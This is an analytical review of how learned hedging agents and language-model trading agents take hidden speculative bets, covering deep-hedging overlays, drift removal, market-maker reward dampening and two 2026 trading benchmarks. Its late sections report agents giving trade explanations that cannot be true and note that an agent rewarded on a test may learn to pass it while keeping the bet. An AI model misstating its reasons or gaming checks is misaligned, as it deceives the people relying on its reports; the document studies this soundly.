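> overlay = shares in the learned hedge − shares in the delta hedge

| CVaR level | Outcomes averaged | Rank correlation with delta hedge | Overlay's average profit | Overlay's CVaR at that level |
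|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 99% | −0.27 | $1.37 | −$1.31 |
| 20% | Worst 80% | −0.27 | $1.37 | −$0.81 |
| 50% | Worst 50% | −0.27 | $1.37 | $0.07 |
| 85% | Worst 15% | 0.94 | −$0.04 | $1.21 |
| 95% | Worst 5% | 0.97 | −$0.37 | $2.12 |

The rank correlation would be 1 if the agent always held more shares when the delta hedge held more. At levels of 50% and below, the learned positions are almost unrelated to the standard hedge. A straight-line fit explains 0.3% of their variation, compared with about 80% at the strict levels. The overlay's average profit of $1.37 is also very large for an option that sold for $3.16.

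### A hedger that sells crash insurance

The overlay's average profit hardly changes between the 1% and 50% levels, which suggests that all these agents ended up at the borrowing limit. With $3.16 from the option and $100 of borrowed money, an agent can hold about 1.03 shares. An agent that holds that many every day has stopped responding to the option, which would explain the weak correlation. François and colleagues don't report the agents' positions, but the profits are about what this strategy would earn.

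Ignoring interest and dividends, the bank's result would be as follows:

| Share price after 63 days | Profit with 1.03 shares |
|---|---|
| $110 | $3.46 |
| $100 | $3.16 |
| $90 | −$7.14 |
| $80 | −$17.44 |

This is nearly the same payoff as selling a put. The bank wanted to remove the risk of the share rising, but it ended up insuring others against a fall. In the paper's profit distributions, the overlays from low CVaR levels also have high average profits and a long tail of large losses.

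This happens because, at a level of 1%, training minimises something very close to the average error, so risk barely affects the objective. The simulated share tends to rise, so holding more of it always raises the average profit.

At the 50% level, training favoured the bet because the worst half of outcomes averaged a profit of $0.61 for the learned hedge and a loss of $0.18 for the delta hedge. This result is more surprising, since a designer might expect a measure of the worst half of outcomes to discourage gambling. But a strategy like selling a put makes money most of the time, so even its worst half contains many gains. At 95%, the average includes only the outcomes with the largest losses, and holding a constant 1.03 shares would do far too badly in those.

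At the strict levels, the learned hedge appears to be a small but real improvement. At 95%, it reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes from $3.22 to $3.10. Its overlay lost money on average and was risky by itself, but the two CVaR figures imply that it gained at least $0.12 on average in the delta hedge's worst 5% of outcomes. It therefore worked like insurance, costing a little in most periods and paying out when the standard hedge failed. A reviewer who finds an overlay in a learned hedge can likewise check its average profit and how it performs when the standard hedge loses, since a speculative overlay would usually profit on average and have no particular tendency to pay out at those times.

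François and colleagues did not test levels between 50% and 85%, so we don't know where the change happens or whether it is gradual. They also suggest objectives that don't reward gains, though they expect these to make the hedge less profitable.

### Why the formal test misses a bet

An overlay counts as a statistical arbitrage if its value under the agent's own risk measure is below zero, meaning that it is safer than doing nothing by that measure. The overlays at 20% and below qualify. The 50% overlay narrowly fails because the worst half of its outcomes averaged a loss of $0.07. But its average profit over all outcomes was $1.37, so the better half must have averaged a profit of about $2.81.

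The 20% and 50% agents probably hold almost the same shares. Their overlays' average profits are within a cent of each other, and their correlations with the delta hedge are the same. The overlays are classified differently because the test measures the 20% agent's overlay on its worst 80% of outcomes and the 50% agent's on its worst 50%. François and colleagues recognise the problem and describe the 50% overlay as very similar to a statistical arbitrage.

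A reviewer should therefore also measure how closely the positions follow the standard hedge, how much the overlay earns on average, and how much it loses in the worst 5% of outcomes. The 5% level should be the same for every agent, regardless of its training objective. An agent trained at 50% would look bad on all three measures.

### Removing the drift from the training data

Since these bets depend on prices rising in the training data, designers could try to remove the rise. Buehler, Murray and colleagues, from JPMorgan and Imperial College London, describe a way to do this in *Deep Hedging* (2021). They point out that ten years of rising share prices would teach a machine to sell puts and hold the market.

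Their method starts by training an agent that has nothing to hedge, so anything it earns comes from betting. They then reweight the simulated price paths, giving less weight to paths where this agent gained and more to paths where it lost. Finally, they train the actual hedger on the reweighted paths.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a $100 share either rises to $110, with a probability of 60%, or falls to $90. The agent's objective is to maximise the average of

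> utility = (1 − e^(−λ × profit)) ÷ λ

where λ is its dislike of risk, here 0.1 per dollar. With nothing to hedge, the best position is 0.20 shares, which gains or loses about $2.03. The weight of each path is multiplied by e^(−λ × profit):

> rise: 0.60 × e^(−0.203) ≈ 0.49

> fall: 0.40 × e^(0.203) ≈ 0.49

After rescaling, each path has a weight of 50%, and the share's expected gain is zero. Suppose the agent has sold a call that pays $10 after a rise and nothing after a fall. Half a share hedges it perfectly. An agent trained on the original paths would hold 0.70 shares, but one trained on the reweighted paths would hold 0.50. The extra 0.20 shares are what the first agent bought when it had nothing to hedge.

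Buehler and colleagues show that this holds generally for this utility function when trading is free:

> hedge from the original paths = hedge from the reweighted paths + best bet with nothing to hedge

The proof uses the fact that the utility function turns the sum of two profits into a product of two exponentials. The exponential for the pure bet is the weight used in the second step, so separating out the bet leaves the hedging problem on the reweighted paths. This gives designers a second way to run the subtraction test. They can train an agent with nothing to hedge and subtract its positions, without a textbook formula for the option.

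To test this, Buehler and colleagues trained agents to hedge a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above a set level. The profits of the agent trained on the original paths were more spread out than the other agent's. When they subtracted the pure bet, the two agents' profit distributions matched.

The researchers then slightly changed the probabilities of the simulated paths, in a direction chosen to hurt the original agent. Its results became much worse, while those of the agent trained without drift barely changed. This shows that the original agent relied on the drift, but it doesn't show how often a real market would shift in that direction.

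There is good reason to expect trouble, though, because François and colleagues estimated their simulator's drift of 15% a year from five years of data. If the market's volatility is between 15% and 20%, the standard error of that estimate is 7 to 9 percentage points. The agent is trained as if the estimate were exact, and it borrows $100 to bet on that drift.

François and colleagues object that drift removal may not be enough, because it is meant to remove statistical arbitrage and the bet at 50% doesn't meet their definition of statistical arbitrage. I don't think the objection succeeds as stated, because Buehler and colleagues define statistical arbitrage more broadly. Their reweighting removes every strategy with a positive expected profit after costs, which would include one that earns $1.37 on average.

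A better objection is that removing the drift takes away the reward for betting without adding much reason to hedge. On paths without drift, an agent trained at the 1% level would be nearly indifferent between a careful hedge and no hedge, so designers would still need a strict risk measure.

Drift removal can also hide real costs. Option buyers tend to pay more than they get back on average, because sellers want compensation for the risk of high volatility. On reweighted paths, buyers lose only trading costs on average, so an agent that hedges by buying options would presumably buy too many.

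### The 2025 study with option hedges

That cost is central to *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), by the same four researchers as the 2024 paper. Their agent hedged a straddle, a call and a put sold together for about $7.55. It could trade the share and another call with a longer life. The benchmark was delta-gamma hedging, which uses the extra option so that the hedge needs less adjustment as the price moves. When trading was free, the learned hedge reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes from $1.93 to $0.51.

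The study's finding of no speculation rests on two tests. The first compared the agent's position in the hedging option with how overpriced or underpriced the option was at each moment, based on the simulator's true probabilities. The correlations were between −0.001 and −0.006, so the agent didn't buy more of the option when it was more underpriced. This doesn't rule out a constant bet, because a position that never changes would also show no correlation with the mispricing.

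The second test was the subtraction test, with delta-gamma hedging as the benchmark. To count as a statistical arbitrage, the overlay would have had to make money on average even in its worst 5% of outcomes, which hardly any bet does. Its CVaR at 95% was between $1.58 and $1.78, depending on trading costs, so it wasn't a statistical arbitrage and passed the test. The researchers also applied a measure that squares losses and ignores gains, but any overlay would have passed because that measure can never be negative.

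The average profits are stronger evidence. Without trading costs, the learned hedges earned between 3 and 9 cents per straddle, compared with 7 cents for the benchmark. An agent with a large profitable bet would have earned more. In the 2024 experiment, by comparison, the agent trained at 1% averaged about $1.92 per option, while the delta hedge averaged $0.55.

The two studies are consistent, because the 2025 agents trained only on strict objectives. One objective was CVaR at 95%, and the other two were squared error over all outcomes and squared error over losses only. Training also penalised any path on which the hedge ever fell behind by more than its starting value. The researchers added this penalty because earlier agents had sometimes doubled their positions to win back losses. They ran the speculation tests only on agents trained with the penalty, so we can't tell whether the strict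 objectives would have been enough without it.

### Market makers and their inventory

For a market maker, the split between spread and inventory profit already does the subtraction. In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner and colleagues got their best results when they scaled down only the gains on inventory and counted losses in full:

> reward = spread earned + inventory gain − max(0, η × inventory gain)

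Here η is the dampening factor, between 0 and 1. With η = 0.6, the earlier market maker that earns $20 from the spread and $500 from a price rise receives a reward of $220. If the price falls by the same amount, its reward is −$480.

Speculation now pays only if the agent's forecasts are good enough. If price moves up and down are equally large, the agent has to be right with a probability of at least

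> p = 1 ÷ (2 − η)

The required accuracy is 50% with no dampening and 71% at η = 0.6. Spooner and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that shrinks gains and losses alike. The required accuracy then stays at 50% however strong the dampening is, which may be why this version didn't help.

The experiments used order book records for ten European shares from January to August 2010. The agents trained on about 120 days of data and then traded on 40 later days. The table gives the average daily profit for four of the shares, plus or minus the standard deviation of daily profits. The unit is 10,000 times the share's average spread.

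| Share | Plain profit as reward | Dampened reward (η = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 ± 155.3 | 13.9 ± 10.6 |
| Vodafone | 6.7 ± 37.3 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |
| Santander | 39.6 ± 255.7 | 5.8 ± 13.2 |
| ING | −11.0 ± 343.3 | −6.7 ± 68.8 |

Dampening reduced the variation in daily profit for all ten shares. Average profit rose for five and fell for the other five. Santander's fell from 39.6 to 5.8, but the original profit could easily have been luck, because its standard error over 40 days is about 40. The dampened agent's average has a standard error of about 2.

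For HSBC, the agent began to switch from large one-sided positions to small ones at a dampening factor of only about 0.1. At that level a forecast needs to be right 53% of the time, so the agent's forecasts were probably not much better than that. Yet under the plain reward, the agent had held large positions for long periods based on those forecasts.

Spooner and colleagues' final agent combined the dampened reward with a better description of the market. It held an average of 104 HSBC shares, long or short, compared with 2,678 for a simple strategy that always quoted at a fixed distance from the market price. The agent made money on seven of the ten shares, broke even on one and lost on ING and Nokia. All of the agents had an inventory limit of 10,000 shares, so a supervisor who checked only that limit could not have told a market maker from a speculator.

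### Changing the drift to expose the bet

Researchers can choose the price trend in an artificial market, rather than rely on the one set of trends in historical data. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), from JPMorgan, took this approach with 20 simulated investors who bought or sold one unit at random in each period. The learning agent competed with other market makers for their orders. Because the investors were equally likely to buy and sell, a market maker with no view on prices would have had an average inventory of about zero whatever the trend.

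The agent held more inventory when the price drifted up than when it drifted down. Its inventory averaged −16 units under a strong downward drift, 1.0 under a weak downward drift, and 10.8 under an equally weak upward drift. The strong drift was ten times as large as the price's volatility setting, which is far beyond anything in a real market. The weak drifts are more realistic, but their results are less clear because random orders alone can easily move the inventory by several units in one period.

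The researchers also tried three penalties on the reward, based on the recent variability of inventory profits, their square, or losses alone. All three made the agent's average position smaller and its inventory profits steadier. The researchers had to set the penalty's strength by trial and error. When it was too strong, the agent avoided inventory risk by quoting such poor prices that nobody traded with it.

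*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis by Óscar Fernández Vicente, studies inventory control as a separate problem. It varies the strength of an inventory term in the reward from 0 to 100 and compares the resulting positions and profits. It also trains agents on several objectives at once and plots the policies that no other policy beats on every objective. The plot lets designers choose explicitly how much profit to give up for a smaller inventory, whereas a single reward leaves that choice implicit in a coefficient. A reviewer can later check the agent against their choice.

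### What simulation cannot show about live markets

In these experiments the test data usually come from the same simulator as the training data. François and colleagues tested their agent on 100,000 new paths, which shows that it didn't memorise the training paths, but the new paths have the same drift and the same kinds of shocks. Given the day's volatility, daily shocks in that simulator follow a normal distribution, so sudden crashes are probably too rare. This would make a strategy that resembles selling puts look safer than it is.

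Testing an agent on real prices helps only if its training didn't already draw on them. The 2025 study applied its hedges to 296 straddles between 1996 and 2020, and they outperformed the benchmarks. But the researchers had fitted their simulator to the same 25 years, so the agent had trained in a market with that period's average returns and volatility.

Simulators also simplify how other traders respond. In Spooner and colleagues' simulator, the agent's orders can't move the price, which is reasonable for small orders but not for a large firm. They also had to guess the agent's place in the queue of orders at each price. In the JPMorgan simulation, most experiments used investors who knew nothing about future prices. In one test, the investors knew the next price moves perfectly, and the agent learned to offload much more of its inventory. An agent trained only with uninformed investors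 might hold on to inventory in a real market just when better-informed traders are selling to it.

The subtraction is harder outside a simulator. The delta hedge depends on an estimate of volatility, and two reasonable estimates can give different numbers of shares, so a live overlay may partly reflect a difference between volatility estimates. The firm also sees only one price path, so it can't learn the overlay's average profit from a single three-month option. If designers put the test into the reward, the agent may learn to pass it while keeping a bet that the test doesn't measure.

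The firm can still compare the agent's position with the delta hedge from the first day. If the delta hedge moves from 0.5 to 0.3 shares as the price falls and the agent stays at 1.03, the designers can tell that something is wrong without 100,000 paths.

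## Experiments with language-model trading agents

An agent that picks shares has no textbook position to subtract from its actual one, so researchers use attribution and regression to find the bets of language-model agents. They also rerun the same agent after changing one thing, such as the company names it sees. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this on a large scale. Zhu and colleagues released KTD-FIN in May, and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* introduced rta-bench-1 in November.

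| | KTD-FIN | rta-bench-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 300 large Chinese companies | 56 large American companies |
| Periods | January 2024 to April 2026 | 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026 |
| What the agent sees | Prices, trading volumes and statistics computed from them | Similar data, plus headlines |
| How often it decides | Every day | Every fifth trading day |
| Factors | A common return and nine style factors | Market, size, growth and momentum |
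| Models | Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.6-Plus, Step-3.5-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Llama 3.2 3B |

Both papers are preprints, so their results may not have been peer reviewed. The models in rta-bench-1 are small or mid-size, so its findings may not apply to the same vendors' largest models.

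### Ten models on Chinese shares

Each KTD-FIN agent started with one million yuan and could buy any share in the CSI 300 index, but could not sell short. It looked up data through six tools, one of which ranked shares by a chosen statistic. The benchmark replaced each company's name with an alias such as "asset_0042" and each date with a day count, so that the agent couldn't trade on market history from its training data.

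Zhu and colleagues used a risk model to split each day's return across factors. In the table, "common" is the return that all the shares had in common, "style" is the part due to the nine factors, and "selection" is the rest. The last column is estimated from each agent's turnover. All figures are percentages of starting capital or percentage points.

| Model | Leaderboard return | Attribution total | Common | Style | Selection | Trading costs (estimate) |
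|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 70.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 48.6 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 10 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 33.3 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 22 |
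| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 18.6 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 5.1 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | −23.7 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | 19 |

Every agent gained from its style tilts, but nine of the ten lost ground through stock selection. Qwen3.6-Plus beat the index, which returned 36.9%, by 48 percentage points, though according to the attribution its stock picks added nothing. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would probably credit the result to good stock picking.

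The two totals differ partly because the leaderboard compounds daily returns and reports the median run, while the attribution adds up daily returns and averages the runs. Approximately,

> compounded return = e^(sum of daily returns − ½ × total variance) − 1

The paper also reports each agent's Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by its volatility), which is enough to estimate the variance. Using that estimate, Qwen3.6-Plus's compounded 85.3% corresponds to a sum of about 71%, close to the 70.3% in the attribution. For GPT-5.5, the estimated sum is 55%, but the attribution total is only 36.9%. Most of that gap probably comes from averaging, because one bad run lowers an average much more than a median. GPT-5.5 ranks second on the leaderboard but only fifth by attribution total.

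Trading costs are harder to locate in the attribution. The simulator charges 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, but the attribution formula has no cost term. Gemini 3.1 Pro traded about 101 times its capital each year, which would have cost it about 22 points over the whole period. If the attribution ignored costs, the busiest traders' totals would be higher than the leaderboard implies by roughly this much, but they aren't. GLM-5.1's leaderboard return corresponds to a total of about 7%, and its attribution total is 5.1%, whereas a total before costs would be near 29%. The totals therefore seem to be net of costs, and the costs must have been included in selection, because the common and style parts depend only on the agent's positions.

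Adding trading costs back makes selection positive for three agents instead of one: about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 2 for MiniMax-M2.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from −38.5 to about −17. Zhu and colleagues attribute the bottom four agents' results to poor picks, but more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfall may be the cost of trading too much. Its designers would fix that by making it trade less often, which is much easier than improving its judgement.

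The paper gives no standard errors for selection, but they can be roughly estimated from each portfolio's concentration, which it reports as the sum of squared weights. If a typical share has a specific volatility of 35% a year, Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection has a standard error of about 13 points over the period, so its −17 points could easily be bad luck. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 lost about 27, 40 and 59 points before costs, each more than three standard errors. The three positive figures are all less than two standard errors. But the nine factors include no industries, so a bet on semiconductor shares would also count as selection, and the true uncertainty is larger.

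### The opposite of the statistical models

Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 statistical models on the same nine characteristics, using data up to 2022, and let them trade the same shares. Fourteen of them beat the index. Here are the average exposures of both groups, in standard deviations from the average share:

| Factor | Language-model agents | Statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Intraday momentum | 1.06 | −0.12 |
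| Volatility over 60 days | 0.23 | −0.66 |
| Variability of trading volume | 0.11 | −0.60 |
| Twelve-month momentum | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Closeness to the 52-week high | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Both groups held long-term winners, but the language-model agents tended to hold volatile shares whose prices had just moved, while the statistical models tended to hold shares with steadier prices. If our $100 million agent behaved like the average language-model agent, its twelve-month momentum exposure would be 0.40, only slightly over the limit of 0.37. A risk model without an intraday momentum factor would miss the largest tilt.

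One recorded decision suggests that the tilt may come from how the agent searches for shares. Step-3.5-Flash used the ranking tool to find the 15 shares with the highest returns over the past 20 days, then built its portfolio from that list. Searching this way tilts the portfolio towards recent winners before the agent compares companies. A reviewer can spot this pattern in the log of tool calls after a few decisions, long before a regression on returns would show it.

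The agents' instructions were to maximise their benchmark score and set no limits on style, so these tilts broke no rule. They would still be unintended exposures for designers who wanted a stock picker and assumed the model would behave like one.

### Ninety-one runs in three American markets

In rta-bench-1, an agent has $100,000 and may hold up to ten shares. It sees only headlines published before the market closed, and its orders fill at the next day's opening price with realistic costs. The benchmark covers three periods. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 12.1% in the rising market of 2026, lost 18.6% in 2022, and gained 17.2% in 2020, which included the Covid crash and the recovery.

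No run had a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any single run because the median standard error was 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would show a significant alpha in only about one run in ten. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the typical agent almost certainly had no useful skill in these three markets.

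In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. The paper calculates this share by adding up the sizes of the return's components and ignoring their signs, so it isn't a share of profit. For example, a run with 6 points from the market, −1 from growth and −2 of alpha would score 78% even though it earned only 3%. Much of the other 22% is probably noise, since an agent whose true alpha is zero would typically show an alpha of 5 or 6 points, positive or negative.

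The agents' market betas ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. They were low because the agents kept about half of their money in cash, which is also why all six models lost less than SPY in 2022. A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any model averaged in either period.

An average beta doesn't show how the agents' market exposure changed during 2020. On 19 February, at the market's peak, the agents had 69% of their money in shares. By the low on 23 March they had 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, only 42%. They had sold near the bottom and bought back late. The regression fits a single beta to each run, so some of the loss from this bad timing appears as negative alpha, which a reader could easily mistake for bad stock picking. Average alpha for 2020 was −8.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

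### Swapping each pick for a random one

A test that needs no risk model can separate the two. If an agent buys a bank's shares on a Monday, the test replaces them with shares of another financial company chosen at random, keeps the day and direction of the trade, and records their return over the next five trading days. It does this for every decision in the run, then repeats the process 1,000 times. An agent without skill should, on average, land at the 50th percentile of these random versions.

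*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* puts the average run at the 54th percentile. A similar test kept each day's portfolio weights but swapped the holdings, so the random portfolios had the same timing as the real one. In that test, the average run was at the 48th percentile. These results suggest that the agents' picks within sectors added no value, whether or not their timing was bad.

The shares the agents bought and the shares they sold both beat SPY, because the benchmark's list contains companies that are large today, and companies usually become large because their shares went up. The bought shares beat SPY by an average of 1.01% over the 20 trading days after purchase, with a t-statistic of 2.8, which would have looked like skill without the swaps. The sold shares beat SPY by 0.94%.

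The swap test has weaknesses too. With 56 companies in 11 sectors, each pick has only about four possible replacements. The test also doesn't remove the effect of style bets. If our $100 million agent bought the recent winners in each sector, it would beat random picks from those sectors whenever momentum stocks outperformed, and its designers would conclude that it was good at choosing companies. They could avoid this by drawing each replacement from shares with similar momentum exposure.

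### Repeating the run

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently on the same data. Two rta-bench-1 runs of one model in one period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. Reruns with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, probably because the seed fixes only the aliases that the model sees and doesn't control its answers. (The code also changed slightly between some of these runs.)

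A difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each model would be mostly luck. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 7.8% that year and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 6.3%. Each model would need about 75 runs for a gap of that size to give a t-statistic of 2. Even then, the result would only show which model did better in that market.

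Exposures seem to vary much less between runs than returns do. GPT-5.6 Luna's six runs with hidden names in 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%, but their market betas were all between 0.34 and 0.37. A few runs may therefore be enough to measure an agent's exposures, though they are too few to judge its skill.

### Hiding and showing company names

The rta-bench-1 experiments compared 43 pairs of runs that differed in whether the model saw real names and dates. Showing the model real names and dates raised market beta by 0.21 on average, and beta was higher in 38 of the pairs. Returns rose by 1.3 points, but the picks were no better.

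GPT-5.6 Luna took more market risk in 2022 when it was given company names. Its average beta rose from 0.29 without names to 0.56 with them, and its average loss grew from 3.7% to 9.7%. The models remembered the period. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given only a company's name and a 20-day window in 2022, its ranking of share moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. But hindsight doesn't seem to explain the added risk, because a model that acted on these memories would have held fewer shares. GPT-5.6 Luna may be more willing to buy companies that it recognises, although the experiments can't confirm this.

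KTD-FIN tests recognition more directly in one version of its experiment, which gave the agent a list of shares and its account balance but no market data. Step-3.5-Flash traded and lost 0.16% when the list showed real tickers, but kept everything in cash when it showed aliases.

Hiding names can also change an agent's behavior in ways unrelated to memory. When Zhu and colleagues hid names and dates from Claude Opus 4.7 over ten short periods, its turnover rose from 21 to 74 times its capital a year, and the share of days on which it made no trades fell from 20% to 2%. The exposures measured in a masked agent may therefore differ from those of the agent that will actually trade. A beta shift of 0.21 is about twice our designers' limit of 0.10. Testers should use aliases to check for memory but real names to measure exposures, preferably on dates after the model's training.

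Masking is also imperfect. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify masked companies, and the best model was right 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Dates were easier to identify, with GLM-5.1 coming within 90 days of the right date 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An agent that can infer the approximate quarter could still use information from its training data about whether the market went up.

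### Taking away the news

In an ablation, researchers remove a piece of information and run an agent again to find out what the agent uses it for. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* reports 18 pairs of runs, with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in which one run of each pair had no news. The average return changed by −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7. In another 18 pairs, the benchmark gave each share the headlines of a different company, with the names altered to fit. Returns changed by −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 1.1.

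Neither change was measurable, but the intervals are wide enough that news could still be worth 3 points a year to an agent.

Removing the news changed the agents' risk in ways that a review of returns alone would have missed. Without news, GPT-5.6 Luna put 13.9 points more of its money in shares, while Gemini 3.5 Flash put in 6.4 points less. These fairly large shifts partly cancelled out, so the average across the two models was an increase of only 3.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The agents' worst five-day loss was also 0.8 points larger without news.

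### Can agents explain their own trades?

Agents in both benchmarks have to give a short reason for each order. In the runs with ordinary news, 29% of decisions cited news. These reasons may have been true even though the agents earned as much without news, since an agent can buy a share because of a headline and make no money from it.

There is good evidence that news influenced purchases. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a share when its news was positive. Of the shares they didn't own, they bought 7.9% of those with good news about earnings or forecasts and 1.6% of those with no good news. The good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns (a rank correlation of 0.004). So when an agent says it bought a share because of good news, that may well be true even if buying on good news earns nothing.

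There is more reason for doubt about sales. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had received bad news within the past three days. When the benchmark hid all news, they still sold 31.2% of such holdings. Presumably the price had already fallen, and that was enough to prompt a sale. If an agent attributed such a sale to the headline, the explanation would be plausible but usually wrong about the cause. The paper doesn't check how often the agents gave this explanation, so we don't know how often they were wrong.

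Some of the stated reasons for trades in the KTD-FIN records cannot be right. The agents saw only market data, with no information about companies' profits or assets, yet Step-3.5-Flash's stated reason for buying one anonymous share was its strong "fundamental support", and its reason for selling another was its high valuation. It also described a chip maker's volatility of 8.31% as "relatively contained", although it bought another share for its low volatility, which was 2.34%. These are a few selected examples from one model, so they do not show how common such reasons are.

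The reply format is another reason for caution. In both benchmarks, the instructions list the share and the trade before the reason. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, it writes the explanation after committing to the trade.

Neither benchmark properly tested whether the headline an agent cited had affected its decision. A proper test would repeat the same decision many times with and without the headline, keeping everything else the same. If the agent buys in 80% of trials with the headline and 30% without it, the headline made a difference. If it buys in 80% of trials either way, the designers should ignore the explanation.

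### Rules, short selling and margin

The agents followed simple instructions much better than they picked shares. Another rta-bench-1 experiment gave GPT-5.6 Luna nine large stocks and index funds to trade, and varied its prompt. One prompt included an instruction to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the benchmark labelled the market as uncertain or risky. In all six pairs of runs, the agent held a smaller percentage of its portfolio in shares with this instruction, by 30.3 points on average. Its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, was 9.4 points smaller.

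| Instruction | Change in share of money held in stocks | Change in maximum drawdown | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% cash in risky markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| Always 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| Always 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | 0.1 |
| Sell anything that has fallen 8% | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| At most 25% in one share | −7.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |

None of the changes in return was statistically significant. In an earlier pilot with three models, returns were 7.3 points higher when four risk rules were applied together. When the experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Luna, returns were 7.5 points lower with the same rules. Both intervals include zero, so the pilot's gain may have been luck. The rules' effect on returns depended mostly on the market. They raised returns by 12.6 points in 2022, when holding fewer shares helped, and lowered them by 25.5 points in 2020, when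 the agents missed much of the rebound.

These rules all concern amounts of money, so an agent can easily check them. Nobody asked the agents to keep their momentum exposure below a limit, and the prompt didn't include that exposure. Designers who need such a limit should enforce it outside the agent.

Another study, with 54 runs of three models, allowed short selling and borrowing. The agents used short positions mostly to bet on falling prices rather than to offset their market exposure. The shares they shorted in 2022 trailed SPY by 1.1% over the next five trading days, and permission to short added 9.0 points to that year's return. In 2020 the agents shorted after the crash, the shorted shares beat SPY by 2.2%, and permission to short reduced that year's return by 14.4 points.

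No agent borrowed to buy more, even though the prompt allowed positions worth up to twice its capital. The highest total was 125% of capital, reached only because prices moved between decisions. This is reassuring, but the result covers only three models trading nine assets. Agents given a share of the profits, or told to catch up after a loss, might behave differently.

### Alpha after factor adjustment: Alpha-R1

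Two other preprints report large alphas. The more ambitious, *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Each day, the model uses a summary of the market to select up to ten of 40 trading signals. A fixed formula then ranks the shares using those signals, and the system buys the top ten and holds them for five days. In 2025, the only test year, the system returned 47.9% on S&P 500 shares and 40.6% on CSI 300 shares.

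| Shares | Alpha after the market (t-statistic) | Alpha after size (t-statistic) | Market beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 38.2% (2.07) | 22.6% (2.04) | 0.18 |
| CSI 300 | 32.0% (2.48) | 20.2% (2.09) | 0.17 |
| Russell 2000 (small American companies) | 59.7% (2.95) | 42.2% (2.46) | 0.12 |
| CSI 1000 (small Chinese companies) | 50.3% (3.02) | 39.8% (2.70) | 0.24 |

The betas are suspicious. A long-only portfolio of S&P 500 shares should usually have a beta near 1, so 0.18 is very low. The S&P 500 figures are also inconsistent. The size regression uses "excess returns", which probably means returns minus those of the index. The portfolio had almost no exposure to size, yet its alpha fell by 15.6 points, presumably because the regression subtracted the full index return. The standard error, calculated by dividing alpha by its t-statistic, also fell from about 18 points to 11. That is odd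 because least squares already chooses the beta that gives the smallest residuals, so subtracting the whole index should have made them larger.

A likely explanation is that the market regression compared returns from different hours. The system trades in the first 30 minutes of the day. If the portfolio's daily returns run from morning to morning while the index's run from close to close, the regression would understate beta, just as it does when prices are stale. Jiang and colleagues could check this by adding the index's returns on neighbouring days to the regression. Until someone does, the alphas in the size column are more reliable.

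Those alphas are still large and significant, but each regression adjusts for only one factor, and none includes momentum, volatility, value or short-term reversal. Jiang and colleagues argue that the system isn't repackaged momentum, because simple momentum strategies earned much less, but comparing returns doesn't measure the system's exposure to momentum. Reversal is an even more obvious omission, since the signals come from a library of price and volume formulas and the system holds shares for five days. On the Russell 2000, simply buying the past week's losers returned about 64%, compared with 80.5% for Alpha-R1. Four of the paper's authors also worked on KTD-FIN, whose nine-factor attribution would be a natural test of the CSI 300 result.

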